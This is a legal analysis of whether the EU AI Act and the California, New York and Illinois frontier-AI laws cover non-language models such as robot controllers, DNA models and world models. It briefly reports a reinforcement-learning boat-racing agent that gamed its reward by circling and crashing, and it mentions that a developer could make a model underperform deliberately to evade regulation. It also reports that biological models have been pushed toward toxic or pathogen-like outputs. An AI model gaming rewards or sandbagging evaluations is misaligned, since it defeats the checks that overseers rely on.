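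The AI Office has a harder task with models that do not produce language than with language models. It first has to find the model, because developers have to notify the Commission only when a general-purpose model reaches the threshold for presumed systemic risk. A business that builds products on the model may file a complaint, but only if it suspects that the model is covered. The AI Office would then need to show that the model competently performs a wide range of tasks, although there are no agreed tests for robots or laboratories. It can request information from the provider of a general-purpose AI model and evaluate the model, but a company that denied being such a provider could object that the AI Office was assuming what it had to prove.

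The company might also argue that the Commission should keep to its own criterion. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about guidelines on competition fines, the Court of Justice held that the Commission cannot depart from such rules in an individual case without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment. That would give the robot manufacturer little protection, because the exception is part of the same guidelines. But the Commission would need to explain why it applied the exception to this model and not to a competitor's.

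### Is "significant generality" too vague?

Companies can fairly complain that they cannot tell from "significant generality" which models count as general-purpose, because the act does not specify how many tasks a model must perform, how different the tasks must be, or how well the model must perform them. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, reads the guidelines to mean that the Commission could not define the category precisely because the definition depends on capabilities, which vary too much.

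The European Commission replies that many companies have to work out whether the rules apply to them, so they need conditions that are simple to check. A developer can estimate compute without testing the model. In July 2025, The Stack's article *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cited a count by the research group Epoch AI of at least 201 models above the compute threshold and another 126 that might be. If each developer had to commission a study of its model's generality, the cost would be hardest on the smallest developers.

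This is a good defence of the criterion for language models, where it settles nearly every case. The criterion is less useful to the developer of a broad non-language model, because paragraph 20 may reverse the quick answer it gives. The deciding question is then again whether the model displays "significant generality".

In the draft, the AI Office rejected the obvious alternative of testing what models can do because it thought benchmarks were "still too immature" to classify models reliably. The Commission is slightly more open to benchmarks in the final text. It says in a footnote that it may take them into account in future, and it promises to keep looking for other ways to assess generality that small companies could use.

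### Measuring abilities instead of compute

Burden and colleagues, whose study for the Joint Research Centre proposed a measure of generality, described in detail what such a test could look like. They started from a theory of human intelligence that psychologists use to design IQ tests, and from earlier research that had adapted it into 14 abilities relevant to AI. These include memory, planning, navigation, visual processing and sensorimotor interaction (sensing the physical world and moving in it). To spare developers the work of testing all 14, the researchers kept only the four listed earlier, which range from attention and search to logical reasoning.

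They recommend measuring these with ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), which first rates each test question for how much of each ability it requires. For example, finding one date in a forty-page lease takes a lot of attention and almost no arithmetic. A language model assigns the ratings by following written instructions that people have checked. The existing collection has more than 16,000 questions from published tests.

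The model then answers the questions, and the evaluator measures its success rate at each level of difficulty. Its score for an ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. To measure each ability separately, the evaluator leaves out questions that require more of some other ability than the level being measured. Otherwise, a model might fail an easy logic puzzle because the puzzle uses difficult vocabulary.

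The method's scores can be used to predict whether a model will answer a new question correctly. These predictions routinely reach at least 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Burden and colleagues would also like to tie the levels to human performance, so that about one person in 1,000 could answer a level 3 question. This would be expensive at the top of the scale, because researchers would need to test roughly 100,000 people to confirm that only one in 100,000 can solve a problem. They would therefore have to estimate the highest levels from easier questions.

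The final step either averages the four scores or counts how many of them reach a pass mark. Burden and colleagues tried this on 15 language models but did not choose a pass mark for the Commission. They observed that a mark of 4 seemed to match what users and experts would intuitively call general-purpose, and they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example of a model that would pass. But in their own results GPT-4o averages 3.90, just below that mark. A DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters passes with 4.13, while Meta's Llama model with 405 billion fails with 3.73. A pass mark of 4 would also exclude GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scores 2.30 and is closely related to the model behind the first ChatGPT, the kind of model that prompted legislators to write these rules.

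With a capability test, the dispute would thus be about where to set the pass mark instead of what "significant generality" means. That would be somewhat better, because the Commission could publish a number and companies could check their models against it. But they could test a model only after training it, whereas they can estimate its compute in advance. A company could also make its model underperform on purpose to avoid the rules, so Burden and colleagues recommend controlled testing conditions.

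### Would the ability test recognise a general system without language?

In principle, the approach of Burden and colleagues would cover models that do not produce language. They first exclude any model that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks, such as a program that can only play chess. But the instructions can be a few demonstrations instead of words. For example, someone could show a chemistry laboratory system three examples of a procedure and see whether it could carry out a fourth.

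The test must suit the kind of input and output the model handles. The researchers list sensorimotor signals and tables of data as modalities, alongside text, images and audio. A model that shows competence in one modality does not have to show it again in the others. For example, an evaluator could test a robot's logical reasoning by sorting a few blocks according to an unstated rule and leaving the robot to sort the rest.

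Comprehension and expression would be the hardest of the four abilities for a model that produces no language. Burden and colleagues call its two parts "verbal comprehension" and "verbal expression", but their definitions include other representations of meaning and other formats. A laboratory system that could read a reaction diagram and draw a correct one might get some credit. It might not need to pass this ability, since one option they suggest is to require a pass in only three of the four.

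The first of two obstacles is practical. All 15 models in the trial were language models, and nobody appears to have built an equivalent collection of tasks for robots or laboratory equipment. Someone would have to design thousands of physical tasks, rate what each one requires and measure how well people do them. Until then, an evaluator could not give the laboratory system a score comparable to GPT-4o's.

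The other obstacle is the choice of abilities. Burden and colleagues left out sensorimotor interaction because many intellectually demanding tasks do not require it, and their final four abilities also omit planning and navigation. They accept that a different selection may be defensible. Under this one, a household robot that mastered 300 different chores would get no direct credit for them, and it could fail the test if it did poorly at abstract reasoning. Yet Article 3(63) refers to "a wide range of distinct tasks" and does not require the tasks to be intellectual. If the Commission adopted this test unchanged, the robot's manufacturer could fall outside rules that the wording of the act seems to apply to it.

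## Do the California, New York and Illinois definitions reach beyond language models?

As worded, the California, New York and Illinois definitions do reach beyond language models. They contain no reference to language, text or self-supervision, and no output test like the European Commission's. The model inside a household robot fails the Commission's criterion because it produces only movements, but it could be a frontier model under California law if it met three conditions. Legislators left those conditions undefined, and as of early December 2026 no court appears to have interpreted any of them, so any answer for a particular system is still an interpretation.

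### Three definitions that build on each other

California's SB 53 sets its scope with three definitions, each of which uses the one before it. In AGORA's copy of the act, an "artificial intelligence model" is "an engineered or machine-based system" with some degree of autonomy. It must "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs", and those outputs must be able to "influence physical or virtual environments". A robot arm influences its physical environment when it lifts a cup, so this definition covers robots as well as language models.

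A "foundation model" is an artificial intelligence model that meets all of these conditions:

- "trained on a broad data set"
- "designed for generality of output"
- "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks"

A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A program that can only play chess falls outside the law no matter how much compute its training used, because it fails the second condition for being a foundation model.

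Some summaries leave out the definition of "foundation model". Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a frontier model in all three states as one trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* includes the term "foundation models". The developer of a very large chess program could wrongly conclude from Crowell & Moring's description that the laws apply to it.

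### How a state court would read an undefined term

State courts start with the ordinary meaning of a law's words in context. If the words allow more than one reasonable reading, judges then consider the law's purpose and legislative history, as the California Supreme Court explained in *Day v. City of Fontana* (2001). Judges often use dictionaries, which New York's highest court called "useful guideposts" in *Rosner v. Metropolitan Property* (2001). Illinois courts work in much the same way. For technical terms, judges generally prefer the meaning that specialists use.

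*People ex rel. Lungren v. Superior Court* (1996) shows how broadly a court can read ordinary words. California voters had banned businesses from releasing certain toxic chemicals into any "source of drinking water", and faucet makers argued that this meant lakes and wells. The California Supreme Court held that a kitchen faucet was also a source, and said that courts generally read civil laws broadly when their purpose is to protect the public. The attorney general could argue that SB 53 should be read broadly for the same reason. A company could reply that a law should give fair warning before it imposes penalties, and that "broad" and "wide" don't specify how much is enough.

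California judges also accept as evidence of a law's meaning committee analyses, which are reports that legislative staff write for members before a vote. The most useful one here is the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for a July hearing. The bill changed a good deal afterwards, but its definition of a foundation model already had the final wording. Courts in New York and Illinois would not have to follow the analysis, but they might find it persuasive because their legislators copied the same words.

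### What makes a data set "broad"?

"Broad" could refer to the size of the data set, the number of kinds of data in it, or the range of subjects it covers. Size is the weakest reading, because few people would call a data set broad if it held a billion recordings of a robot closing the same drawer. California's definition closely resembles the European Parliament's 2023 definition of a foundation model, which referred to broad data "at scale". That wording suggests that the Parliament's drafters distinguished breadth from size.

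If a data set had to contain several kinds of data, such as text and images, a model trained only on text would not qualify. Such models are the ones legislators most clearly wanted to regulate, so a court would almost certainly reject this reading.

The range of subjects is the best reading, and it fits the committee staff's description of foundation models as trained on extensive data sets "covering a wide range of knowledge and skills". Skills can be physical, so recordings of robots cooking, sewing and repairing bicycles would probably count. Data from a single field is harder to classify. A biologist would consider a collection of protein sequences from every known organism varied, but almost everyone else would consider it narrow. A system that learns only from its own experience is also hard to classify, because it may not have a data set in the ordinary sense.

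### Does "designed for generality of output" depend on what the developer intended?

The word "designed" could refer to the developer's purpose or to the features of the finished model. Suppose a company builds a controller for warehouse robots and then finds that it can also cook, clean and assemble furniture. If "designed" refers to purpose, the company could argue that it never designed the controller for general output. If it refers to features, a court would look at what the controller can produce and why, for instance whether its engineers let it command any joint of any robot or only a forklift's arms.

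The features reading is better for three reasons. The first is that the US Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a case about a local law on items "designed" for use with illegal drugs. The Court took the word to refer to the objective features that a manufacturer gives a product. That decision does not bind a state court interpreting its own state's law, but it is a natural source of guidance.

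SB 53 also uses different words when purpose matters. A developer must publish the "intended uses" of a frontier model, and a person can qualify as a frontier developer based on the computing power that person "intends to use". Courts usually assume that legislators who choose different words mean different things.

California's legislators also told the officials who review some of the act's definitions each year to prefer tests that people other than the developer can verify. An outsider can examine a model's outputs much more easily than its developer's state of mind. The instructions apply to future changes and not to the current wording, so they only modestly support a test based on outputs.

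Purpose would still matter as evidence against a company that had promoted its controller as general. Conversely, a company might retrain a general model to do nothing but monitor pumps. The European Commission believes a model can remain general-purpose after its developer has tuned it for one field. In California the company would have a better argument, because it could say that it designed the new version for a narrow output.

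"Generality of output" does not seem to require several types of output, because a chatbot that produces only text is the standard example of a foundation model. Its output is general because text can express many different things. A robot's movements can be general in the same sense. The committee's staff wrote that outputs could be numbers, text, audio, video or movement.

### How adaptable must a model be?

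The third condition is easier for an unusual system to meet than its EU counterpart. Article 3(63) requires a general-purpose model to be already capable of performing many tasks competently, whereas a foundation model only needs to be adaptable to them. Suppose a laboratory system has learned general techniques, such as measuring, mixing and heating, but needs another week of training before it can perform any particular experiment well. When its main training run ends, it might fail the EU test and still meet California's condition.

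The condition would exclude almost nothing if it covered every model that could be retrained, because an engineer with enough time and compute can retrain almost any neural network to do almost anything. The committee described foundation models as ones that developers can fine-tune for specific tasks. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, and it normally takes far less compute than training a new one. A sensible test would therefore be whether adapting the model saves most of the work of starting again. A chess program would not count as adaptable to folding laundry, for example, because retraining it would save almost none of that work.

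The phrase "distinctive tasks" is slightly odd, since "distinctive" usually means "characteristic". Legislators probably meant "distinct", which is how the committee's staff paraphrased it. The state laws don't specify a number of tasks, so "wide range" is about as vague as the EU's "significant generality". They also contain nothing like the Commission's ten examples.

### Signs that legislators were thinking of language models

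Every developer of a frontier model must publish "the languages supported by the frontier model". This item does not exempt developers whose models handle no language, and the developer of a robot that learns by watching could answer "none". A lawyer could still argue that the item makes very little sense for such a robot, and that legislators therefore assumed every frontier model would handle language. But the next item on the list is the "modalities of output" that the model supports, which would be pointless if every model produced only text.

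The committee's staff clearly had language models in mind when they gave examples. They named OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, all of which are built around language. They also treated "frontier models" and "general purpose AI" as synonyms.

The staff's account of the dangers was wider, and they evidently knew that a system without conversational ability could be dangerous. One of their examples was a system trained by reinforcement learning to play a boat-racing video game. It scored more points by circling a harbour, hitting other boats and catching fire than it could by finishing the race. Another was a drug-design system that researchers altered in 2022 to favour toxic molecules. Within six hours it had produced 40,000 candidates for chemical weapons. SB 53 would apply to neither system, because both were specialised and neither took anything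 close to 10^26 operations to train.

The legislators' own findings support the same conclusion, but only weakly. They wrote that AI, "including new advances in foundation models", could improve medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science. Specialised programs do much of the forecasting in those fields, but the sentence is about AI in general and does not imply that all those programs are foundation models.

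The rule for counting compute is better evidence of breadth, though its significance is easy to overstate. A developer must add up the compute used in the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". If the original run took 8 × 10^25 operations and later reinforcement learning took 3 × 10^25, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 puts the model over the threshold. Cooley makes the same point about New York's version, that later training can push a model over the threshold.

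The rule shows that reinforcement learning does not exempt a model from the law. But the legislators described it as something a developer does to "a preceding foundation model", which is how companies train chatbots. If a system were trained by reinforcement learning from the start, the compute would count toward the original training run. The developer would still have to check whether the system met the three conditions.

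### How the definition developed

The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the Illinois threshold to that order and notes that it required developers of models that large to report to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The order had its own definition of a "dual-use foundation model", a model with both civilian and military or otherwise dangerous uses. Such a model had to be trained on broad data, "generally" use self-supervision, have at least tens of billions of parameters and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

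Self-supervision was closer to a condition in that list than it is in the EU definition, which introduces it with "including". The word "generally" softened it, but the developer of a system trained purely by reinforcement learning could still have argued that its model did not use self-supervision. State legislators took the order's threshold but left out the phrase about self-supervision. A judge could infer that they did not want to tie their laws to one training method, although there seems to be no record that they discussed it.

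California's first attempt at a frontier law, SB 1047, did not require a model to be general. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes the bill as it stood in June 2024. The bill defined a "covered model" as an AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, or one that a developer made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. A weather model could have qualified on training compute and cost alone. But the committee's staff described the bill as dealing with "powerful, generally-capable models", so they seem to have assumed that any model that expensive would be general.

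Both houses of the California Legislature passed the final version of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) in late August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous".

SB 53 did not address that warning. Its drafters kept the 10^26 threshold and added the three conditions, so a specialised model now falls outside the law at any size. They included a finding that models from smaller companies might one day need further legislation, but it concerns foundation models, which are general by definition. The committee's staff listed the EU AI Act among the bill's inspirations, which may explain why its wording resembles the European Parliament's.

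The bill narrowed again between July 2025 and its enactment in September. In the July version, a company became a "large developer" by training one foundation model above the threshold, and its duties also applied to its other foundation models. It had to explain in its safety plan why it left any of them out. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later analysed a version that used the term "frontier model" instead. In the enacted text, the main duties apply only to models that are themselves above 10^26.

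This change matters for non-language systems. A company with a chatbot trained using 3 × 10^26 operations and a general robot model trained using 10^25 would have had to publish a transparency report for each model under the July version, but the enacted version requires one only for the chatbot.

### Did New York's amendment narrow the law?

The amendment removed some unusual systems from the scope of New York's law and added others. As legislators first passed it, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a "frontier model" as an AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with compute costs above $100 million. It also covered models made by "knowledge distillation", in which a developer uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities, if the smaller model's compute cost more than $5 million. An earlier print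 of the bill did not have the $5 million minimum. A model could meet either definition without broad training data, general output or adaptability.

Governor Hochul and the legislature then replaced most of this text with California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that lawmakers introduced the replacement a day before the 2026 session opened. There were two identical bills, A9449 in the Assembly and S8828 in the Senate, and legislators passed the Senate bill. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* lists only one printed version of that bill, from January, so legislators do not appear to have changed the wording before Hochul signed it in March.

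The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines "artificial intelligence model", "foundation model" and "frontier model" in the same words as California, apart from punctuation and numbering.

Removing the $100 million cost test made the law wider in one respect. On chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second, a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations would take about 76 million chip-hours. The compute would cost about $153 million at $2 per chip-hour, and about $76 million at $1. The original act would have covered the model at the higher price but not an identical model at the lower price. As computing gets cheaper, the cost test would have excluded more models.

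The table applies both versions to four imaginary systems, on the assumption that any developer that had trained a frontier model had spent more than $100 million on training such models. The original act's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than that amount.

| System | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Chess program: 1.1 × 10^26 operations, $153 million | Covered | Not covered, because its output is not general |
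| Laboratory system trained on many kinds of experiment: 1.1 × 10^26 operations, $153 million | Covered | Probably covered |
| The same laboratory system, trained for $76 million | Not covered, because it cost too little | Probably covered |
| Small distilled copy of a covered robot model: $10 million of compute, fewer than 10^26 operations | Covered | Probably not covered, although the large model may be |

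The distilled copy could matter a lot in robotics. A robot has limited room for chips, so a company may train a large model in a data centre and sell customers a smaller one that fits inside the machine. Both could have been frontier models under the original act, but under the amendment the smaller one needs more than 10^26 operations of its own to qualify, unless a court treats distillation as a "material modification" of the large one. That reading would be strained, because distillation normally produces a separate model.

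Developers of large general systems that do not use language mainly lose certainty about whether the definitions cover their models. They used to need only the number of operations training took and what those operations cost, but now they also have to decide whether the training data were broad, the output general and the model adaptable.

The amendment did improve one definition for such systems. The original act defined artificial intelligence as working toward "human-defined objectives", so a company whose system set its own goals might have argued that the system was not covered. The amendment adopted California's wording, "explicit or implicit objectives", which leaves much less room for that argument.

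### How Illinois differs

Illinois's enacted *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same three conditions and compute threshold but changes some of the surrounding definitions. The table compares it with the California and New York laws.

| Term | California and New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence model | Defined in the act | Not defined; the act takes "artificial intelligence" from another Illinois law |
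| Foundation model | Three conditions | Same |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations, including later training | Same |
| Frontier developer | Someone who trained or began training a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough compute | Someone who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model with enough compute |
| Deploy | Excludes sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation | Also excludes sharing it mainly for research |
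| Person | California's list has no definition; New York's covers individuals and nongovernmental bodies | Close to New York's |

Illinois also defines "covered employee" in the same list, but that definition doesn't affect which models the act covers. Its definitions of catastrophic risk, critical safety incident, model weight and large frontier developer match California's in substance.

Illinois's lack of a definition of "artificial intelligence model" could matter most to a company with an unusual system. Legislators there took the meaning of "artificial intelligence" from the Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act, a law about digital copies of people's voices and appearance. They added that it "includes generative artificial intelligence", which implies that other kinds count too. But in Illinois a robotics company cannot rely on California's reference to physical environments, and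 has to check its system against a definition that legislators wrote for a different problem. If that definition turned out to be narrower, Illinois law might not cover a system that California and New York cover.

The wording of "frontier developer" could affect companies that build robots on another developer's language model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company is not a frontier developer in New York if it only uses, hosts or builds applications on other developers' models. It is less certain whether a company that retrains such a model is a frontier developer, because the retrained model's total compute includes the original training run, so it may be a frontier model.

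In California and New York, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, the required compute. A company that adds only 10^24 operations to a model another firm trained with 2 × 10^26 probably doesn't meet that requirement. Illinois legislators left out the wording about having used or intending to use the compute. The company could still argue that "using computing power" refers to its own computing, but the attorney general could answer that it had trained a frontier model and that the act counts the original run. The omission also makes it less clear when a company becomes a frontier developer in Illinois. In California, a company that intends a training run to pass 10^26 operations is a frontier developer from the first day of the run, while in Illinois it could argue that it becomes one only when the run crosses the threshold.

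## Are existing models for biology, robots and simulated worlds covered?

Existing models in these areas are mostly not covered. None of the five models in the table below appears to have reached the threshold of 10^26 training operations set by California, New York and Illinois. Only one of them, which generates video from text, clearly meets the European Commission's indicative criterion. The hardest case under EU law is Evo 2, a model of DNA, because it performs many tasks that all belong to one field.

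All five learned from recorded data. Most of the compute figures are estimates based on the model sizes, data volumes and chip-hours that the developers published.

| Model | Training data | Training compute | Range of tasks | EU AI Act | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, a genome model (2025) | 9.3 trillion letters of DNA | About 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP | Predicts effects of mutations, finds features of genes, writes new DNA | Fails the criterion on output; arguable under paragraph 20 | Not covered: about 45 times too little compute |
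| Octo, a robot controller without a language model at its core (2024) | 800,000 recorded robot episodes | At most about 10^21 FLOP | Handles objects with several kinds of robot arm | Very probably not covered | Not covered |
| OpenVLA, a robot controller built on a language model (2024) | 970,000 robot demonstrations, plus the language model's own data | About 10^23 FLOP, nearly all of it from the language model | Handles objects on spoken-style instructions | Probably no separate duties for the robot version | Not covered |
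| V-JEPA 2, a world model without text (2025) | More than 1 million hours of video | Roughly 10^22 FLOP | Recognises actions, predicts events, helps a robot plan | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Cosmos, a family of world models (first release, 2025) | 20 million hours of raw video | Less than 8 × 10^25 FLOP for the whole family | Generates video of driving, robots, people and nature | Probably covered | Not covered |

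### Is DNA a language?

The Arc Institute, a research non-profit in California, built Evo 2 with Nvidia and several universities. The model is trained like a language model, except that it predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence instead of the next piece of text. To judge a mutation, a researcher compares the probabilities that Evo 2 assigns to the normal and altered versions of the gene. If the altered version is much less probable, the mutation is more likely to be harmful. The model can also continue a sequence, and its developers used it to generate DNA as long as a simple bacterium's genome.

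The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters. The usual formula for training compute, 6 × parameters × training tokens, gives 6 × (4.0 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. This is 22 times the compute threshold in the Commission's criterion, so Evo 2 meets the criterion if DNA counts as language.

In *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (2025), Melissa Hopkins, a health security adviser at Johns Hopkins University, argues that biological models could meet the European Commission's language criterion because the Commission never specified *human* language. Her main example is ESM3, a family of protein models from EvolutionaryScale. In her view, ESM3 reads and writes the language of proteins, in which different combinations of amino acids have different meanings. The Commission also counts computer code as text, which supports her argument because code is not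 a language people speak.

Hopkins adds that ESM3 uses proteins to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which were the Commission's reasons for favouring language. This argument is weakest on communication, because a user can't ask a question or read an explanation in amino acids. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, want the EU to regulate ESM3, but they conclude that the Commission meant human language. ESM3 does accept keywords describing what a protein should do, and it can fill in missing ones, but a few such labels fall far short of the conversation and reasoning the Commission had in mind.

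Qureshi and colleagues focus on ESM3-open, the smallest version, which anyone can download. They put its training compute at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, but they seem to have confused it with the largest version. With the 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens they report, the formula gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so reaching their figure would have required about 165 passes through the data. Hopkins gives 10^24 FLOP for ESM3-large, which has 98 billion parameters and is available only through the company's own service. ESM3-open therefore probably fails both the compute and output halves of the criterion, while ESM3-large fails only on output.

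### Many tasks within one field

Even if DNA and proteins are not language, a biological model can still qualify under the exception in paragraph 20. Article 3(63) does not require the tasks to come from different fields. Evo 2 also fits recital 98, because it has 40 billion parameters, well above the one billion mentioned there, and was trained by self-supervision on a very large data set.

Qureshi and colleagues make a similar argument for ESM3. It can design new proteins, predict their shapes, work backwards from a shape to a sequence, and suggest what an unfamiliar protein does. They locate its generality in the fact that it can do all this with little retraining for each task. Researchers already treat generality in biology as a category. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* sorts 1,196 models released since September 2024 into nine groups, one of which is "general-purpose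 biology AI". (That group also includes the leading language models, so it is not evidence that there are many general models trained only on biology.)

The best argument that the definition does not cover these models is that it has two separate conditions. A model might perform a wide range of biological tasks and still lack "significant generality", because those tasks all belong to one field. The Commission's example of a model that simulates weather or physical systems supports this reading, since such a model can forecast rain, wind and temperature and the Commission still treats it as narrow.

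It makes more sense to count Evo 2's tasks by what people can do with it than by what it calculates. A doctor might use it to interpret a patient's mutation, a microbiologist to find out which genes a bacterium needs to survive, and an engineer to draft a synthetic genome. Success at one of these jobs does not guarantee success at the others. A company could also argue that Evo 2 performs only one task, which is to judge how likely a sequence of DNA is. But by that reasoning a language model would also perform only one task, since it only judges how likely a sequence of words is.

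To be covered, Evo 2 must also perform many tasks "competently". *Artificial Intelligence for Biology* (Ruiz Serra, Fortuna and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that an analysis of more than eight million sequences from 150 species found uneven performance across the tree of life. It also warns that EU law, including the AI Act, assumes methods for assessing biological models that nobody has developed yet. To show that Evo 2 is competent at many tasks, a regulator would have to assemble the tests itself.

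Hopkins also argues that biological models are general because they work well together. For example, one model might write a viral genome and another predict how dangerous the virus would be. This is a good reason to worry about such models, but it is little evidence that each one is general. It is relevant only to the definition's integration condition, which even a very narrow model can meet.

The better view is that a model can be general within one field if its uses are different enough, because the legislators defined the category by tasks, not subjects. Evo 2 could plausibly qualify. But the Commission seems unlikely to pursue Evo 2's developers while its own guidelines suggest otherwise, and no court appears to have considered the question. Ruiz Serra and colleagues, writing for the Commission's science service, conclude that the act does not fully capture the risks specific to biology,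 although their report does not necessarily represent the Commission's position.

### What "biological sequences" are doing in Annex XIII

The AI Act mentions biological data in its rules on systemic risk. Before the Commission designates a model under *Article 51*, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, training data, abilities and number of users. Point (d) covers the model's input and output modalities, such as text to text or text to image, and "the specific type of inputs and outputs (e.g. biological sequences)".

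This shows that the drafters expected some general-purpose models to process DNA or proteins, but not that they expected a model that processed nothing else to qualify. They may have been thinking of a chatbot that could also read genomes. The example still has a purpose on that reading, because this ability might make a chatbot more dangerous.

Point (d) also refers to state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities "for each modality". The drafters are unlikely to have asked the Commission to judge each modality by its own standard if they thought only language could make a model powerful enough to matter. The annex therefore gives modest support to the view that a non-language model can be general-purpose, and it certainly makes it harder to argue that the legislators never considered such models.

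Point (d) cannot make a narrow model general-purpose. Article 51 applies to "a general-purpose AI model", so the Commission has to establish that a model is general-purpose before designating it. A model that was excellent at designing viruses but useless for anything else could therefore be extremely dangerous and still have no systemic risk in the legal sense.

Qureshi and colleagues want the Commission to interpret "generality" broadly enough to cover ESM3 and then designate the model. To argue for designation, they divide the path from intending a biological attack to carrying it out into seven stages. They judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing a pathogen, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon. They admit that these ratings are subjective and untested. Other researchers they cite doubt that today's biological models add much to the real-world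 risk, since an attacker would still need materials, a laboratory and considerable skill.

The evidence that people can misuse Evo 2 is firmer. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, but according to Ruiz Serra and colleagues, other researchers still got it to produce sequences closely resembling dangerous human pathogens. That would be relevant to a designation only after the Commission had decided that Evo 2 was general-purpose. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have designated any biological model.

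### The American threshold for biological data

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, the source of the states' 10^26 threshold, dealt with biological models more directly by setting a reporting threshold of 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* notes that this was a thousandth of the threshold for any other model.

The lower threshold made sense because biological models are much smaller than leading language models. With a single threshold of 10^26, none of them would have been reported to the government. Evo 2's training compute was about 22 times the biological threshold, but its developers released it in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order.

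State legislators did not adopt the separate threshold for biology. Evo 2 is not a frontier model under their laws, though it may well be a foundation model if a court accepts that genomes from every branch of life are a "broad data set". The only provision in SB 53 that might apply to it as a foundation model is voluntary. In AGORA's copy of the act, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models below the threshold.

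The European Commission's guidelines make it doubtful that the EU's rules on generative AI apply to biological design tools. Before the guidelines were published, NTI assumed that the rules would apply, which was a natural reading of the AI Act's broad wording.

### Robot controllers with and without a language model

Octo is a robot controller trained mostly from scratch. A team led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained it on 800,000 recordings of robots handling objects. It receives camera images and either a picture of the goal or a short instruction, and it outputs movements. A small language model converts the instruction into numbers, but the core of Octo was not trained on text and cannot write any.

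The team could teach Octo a new task with about 100 demonstrations. It learned to insert a peg, load a coffee machine and put toy bread in a toaster, among other things, and it succeeded about 72 per cent of the time on six such tasks. This adaptability would help it meet the third condition in the state definitions. But the largest version has only 93 million parameters, and its 14 hours of training used at most about 10^21 FLOP. That is about 100 times below the Commission's compute threshold and 100,000 times below the states'.

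A developer can't easily close that gap with robot data alone. A controller with 10 billion parameters would need to train on about 1.7 × 10^15 tokens to reach 10^26 operations. If each second of robot recordings supplied 1,000 tokens and no data were reused, a single robot would need about 53,000 years to record that much. Many companies therefore start with a model already trained on text and pictures from the internet, and then train it to move a robot. Engineers call the result a vision-language-action model.

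A team led by Stanford researchers built OpenVLA this way and released it in 2024. They started from a model based on the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 and replaced 256 rarely used tokens with codes for robot movements. They then trained it on 970,000 demonstrations. By the formula, training Llama 2 took about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. The robot training took 21,500 chip-hours, or about 10^22 FLOP if the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

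The total is so close to 10^23 that the Commission's 30 per cent error margin could put it on either side of the threshold. OpenVLA's output is also hard to classify, because the model still has most of Llama's vocabulary but its developers trained it to respond only with movement codes. A regulator would have to decide whether a model "can generate language" when it has the means to do so but no longer does.

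Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. OpenVLA used about 12 per cent, so its developers would probably have no duties of their own. Meta would keep any duties it had for Llama 2.

The result is different when a large AI company turns its own language model into a robot controller. Google DeepMind built Gemini Robotics on its Gemini models, and version 1.5, from September 2025, generates reasoning in ordinary language before it moves, so it meets the output half of the EU criterion. Under the state laws, the compute used to train the original Gemini model counts towards the robot version because the same developer trained both. Google does not publish that figure, but if it is above 10^26, Gemini Robotics could be a frontier model even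 though its main output is movement.

Two robots that do the same housework could therefore have a different legal status because one of them learned to read first.

### World models

A world model predicts how a scene will change, for example where a cup will end up if a robot pushes it. A robot can use these predictions to compare plans before it moves, and a carmaker can use them to simulate accidents that would be too dangerous to stage. Whether a world model meets the EU criterion depends mainly on whether a user can control it with text.

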